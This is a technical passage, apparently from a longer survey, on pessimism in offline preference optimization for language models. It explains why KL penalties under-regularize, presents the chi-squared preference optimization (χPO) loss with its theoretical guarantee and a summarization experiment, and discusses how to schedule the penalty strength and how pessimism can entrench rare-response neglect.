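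The method still needs overlap for the policy it is meant to match. If the best policy's actions always have at least some fixed positive probability in the data, the learned policy's shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, however rare the other actions are. This helps when an adaptive experiment has gradually stopped trying the treatments that seem worse. A matching lower bound shows that no method can guarantee a faster rate over all problems with the same coverage, though another method may do better on a particular problem. The theory also requires known propensities, which public preference datasets often lack.

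### Why the KL penalty is too weak

Estimating a standard error for every policy is impractical with a large language model. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, replace it with a quantity that training can control, a policy's average importance weight on its own responses:

$$K_\pi=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

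where the reference policy is also the data policy. This is the square of the coverage coefficient in Tang, Chen and He's bound, so a reward model with a root mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference policy's responses has an average error of at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{K_\pi}$ on the new policy's. For any $\beta>0$,

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{K_\pi}\;\le\;\beta K_\pi+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}.$$

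Subtracting $\beta K_\pi$ from the predicted reward therefore gives a lower bound on the true reward, apart from a constant that is the same for every policy. Maximizing this difference is a form of pessimism. Up to a constant and a factor of two, $K_\pi$ is the chi-squared divergence of $\pi$ from the reference policy.

The KL divergence grows too slowly for this purpose. For a policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of 1 in 100, the KL divergence is 4.6 and $\sqrt{K_\pi}$ is 10. At 1 in a million, the KL divergence is 13.8 and $\sqrt{K_\pi}$ is 1,000, so the possible error in the reward grows a hundredfold while the KL penalty only triples.

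Huang and colleagues illustrate the danger with an example that has four possible responses and 10,000 training pairs. One response makes up half the data and has a true reward of ½. Two rare responses each appear on average once in 20,000 responses, and one has a true reward of 1 and the other 0. The fourth makes up the rest and has a true reward of 0. There is a 14 percent chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the reward model may then give the high reward to the wrong one. With a KL penalty at $\beta=0.01$, the policy then gives this worthless response almost every time. Adding the chi-squared penalty limits it to 0.2 percent of the policy's responses.

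In this small example, a KL penalty with $\beta=0.1$ would also work, and the policy would give the worthless response only 1.5 percent of the time. But the value of $\beta$ below which the policy overoptimizes falls only with the logarithm of the number of pairs. Going from 10,000 pairs to 100 million halves it, so the penalty can hardly be relaxed as the data improve. Huang and colleagues prove, with a more elaborate construction, that in some problems no choice of $\beta$ works well for DPO.

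### A one-line change to DPO

Their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), keeps the KL penalty and adds the chi-squared one. With $z=\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, setting the derivative of the new objective to zero gives

$$r(y)=\beta\,(z+\log z)+\text{constant}.$$

The $z$ comes from the chi-squared term and the logarithm from the KL term. The chi-squared penalty alone can push a response's probability to exactly zero, where this equation fails. The KL term prevents that. As in DPO, the constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the loss is

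$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\phi(z_w)-\beta\,\phi(z_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \phi(z)=z+\log z,$$

where $z_w$ and $z_l$ are the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses. DPO uses $\log z$ in place of $\phi(z)$. The full method also caps the difference inside the loss at twice the largest possible reward.

For ratios below 1, the logarithm dominates and χPO behaves much like DPO. At large ratios, χPO requires much more reward for the same increase in the ratio. Raising a ratio from 50 to 100 requires an extra reward of $0.7\beta$ under DPO and $50.7\beta$ under χPO. If rewards span a range of $R$, the optimal policy's ratios can reach about $e^{R/\beta}$ with a KL penalty alone, but only about $1+R/\beta$ with both KL and chi-squared penalties. In the three-response example at $\beta=0.2$, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

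The KL penalty alone gives C 83 percent of the time at $\beta=0.2$, and the combined penalty gives A 15 percent of the time, B 78 percent and C 7 percent. If C is worth 2, as the reward model predicts, the expected reward is 1.83 with the KL penalty alone and 0.92 with the combined penalty. If C is worth −2, the expected rewards are −1.51 and 0.65, respectively.

Like DPO's loss, the new loss does not determine the probabilities of responses missing from the dataset. To bound them, the theory assumes a limit on how much the rewards implied by any policy in the class can differ between responses. If the dataset compares only A with B and the limit is 4, twice the reward range, a policy that fits these comparisons at $\beta=0.2$ can give C at most 16 percent of the time. Under the same limit, DPO could give C almost always. The cap inside the loss does not enforce this limit for missing responses,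 because it applies only to pairs in the dataset.

### The guarantee and the experiment

Under this assumption, and if the policy class contains the optimum of the combined objective, the theorem by Huang and colleagues bounds the shortfall in true reward. For every comparison policy $\pi$ at once, it is at most a constant times

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{K_\pi}+\beta K_\pi+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta},$$

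where $\varepsilon^2$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The first term is the reward model's possible error on the comparison policy. The second is the cost of too much caution and the third the cost of too little. Only the comparison policy's coverage matters, whereas the corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy in the class. The constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards, so the formula cannot say how many pairs a real project needs.

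The guarantee also depends on the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, coverage of a single policy is not enough for any method. Another proposed form of pessimism adds an ordinary fine-tuning term to the DPO loss to keep the reference policy's responses likely. Huang and colleagues show that this method lacks the guarantee unless the policy class satisfies a convexity condition that language models do not meet.

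χPO was tested on the Reddit summarization task with a one-billion-parameter model. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each model's summaries to a baseline, averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

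χPO is much more forgiving of a weak penalty or long training. But the same $\beta$ is a stronger penalty in χPO than in DPO, so it is fairer to compare each method at its best setting. There the difference is 0.7 points, which is within the noise. The experiment supports the claim that χPO resists overoptimization, and gives little evidence that it produces a better model than well-tuned DPO.

Huang and colleagues call these tests preliminary, and the summaries tested are short. The limit on $z$ becomes strict for long responses because $z$ is a product over tokens. With a reward range of 2 and $\beta=0.05$, a 1,000-token response can become at most about 41 times as likely, an average increase of 0.4 percent per token. The KL penalty allows an average increase of 4 percent per token.

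Like the KL penalty, the chi-squared penalty measures distance from the reference policy, so it can be too weak when another model generated the data.

### Penalties that fade and penalties that stay

Jin and colleagues' penalty is a multiple of a standard error, so it shrinks toward zero as data accumulate, much like Dorn's clipping threshold. With unlimited data from the same data policy, the optimum is "always C", as it would be under plain reward maximization.

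χPO with a fixed $\beta$ behaves differently. The term $\beta K_\pi$ in the bound does not depend on the amount of data. At $\beta=0.2$ the policy gives C 7 percent of the time even after a billion comparisons have established that C is best. The theory instead recommends making $\beta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. The table starts from $\beta=0.2$ at 1,000 pairs, follows that rule and assumes that the learned rewards are correct.

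| Pairs | β | Probability of C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 7% | 0.92 |
| 4,000 | 0.1 | 12% | 1.11 |
| 16,000 | 0.05 | 21% | 1.21 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 48% | 1.48 |
| 400,000 | 0.01 | 94% | 1.94 |

The same loss is therefore a temporary safeguard if the developer lowers $\beta$ as the dataset grows, and a permanent change of objective otherwise. A developer who tunes $\beta$ on one dataset and reuses the value on one a hundred times larger has made the change permanent, probably without intending to. The best value at any dataset size depends on how well the data cover the best policy, which nobody knows in advance. Jin and colleagues choose the strength of their penalty by cross-validation.

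No schedule helps with a structural violation. If C can never appear, its lower bound stays at −2 and pessimism keeps returning "always B". That policy is right if C is worth −2, but it loses one point of reward if C is worth 2.

### Does pessimism entrench old habits?

Pessimism favours responses that the data policy produced often. In the example with 1,000 rated responses, a response that makes up 1 percent of the data and is worth 1.5 has a lower bound of 0.87. B is worth 1 but has a lower bound of 0.88, so pessimism selects B. The better response may be rare in the data for reasons unrelated to its quality, but the penalty is the same whatever the reason.

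The problem gets worse if the new model generates the next dataset. A developer who chooses "always B" after 100 responses and then collects data only from that model will never see C again. This turns a practical violation of overlap into a structural one, and the penalty on C can no longer shrink. χPO is less prone to this problem. At $\beta=0.2$ it raises C's share from 1 to 7 percent, so the next dataset would contain more evidence about C.

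Huang and colleagues argue that their penalty is not too conservative, because the chi-squared divergence measures how far a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy, so the penalty is strong only where the rewards are uncertain. This argument is convincing when the reward model learns about each response separately, but less so when it generalizes well. An unusual wording of a familiar answer can have a very large ratio even though the reward model scores it accurately, and χPO penalizes it as heavily as a truly unfamiliar answer.

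Pessimism is a rule for choosing what to deploy, and a developer can use a different rule for choosing what to label. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* reverses the sign of the fine-tuning term described above, so training favors responses the reference policy rarely gives. Ma and colleagues suggest collecting data where it would most reduce worst-case uncertainty, which an analyst can calculate before seeing any new outcomes. In their simulation, overlap was poor in the middle of the covariate range and at both ends, with nearly the same propensities in each place. When they sampled the middle, where existing data on both sides already limited the possible outcomes, the trimmed interval covered the true effect just 5 percent of the time. Sampling the ends raised coverage to 90 percent.

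In the three-response example, a developer with 100 rated responses would deploy B. On average, two more ratings of C would be enough to reverse that choice, compared with about 165 more ratings of responses drawn from the old data policy.
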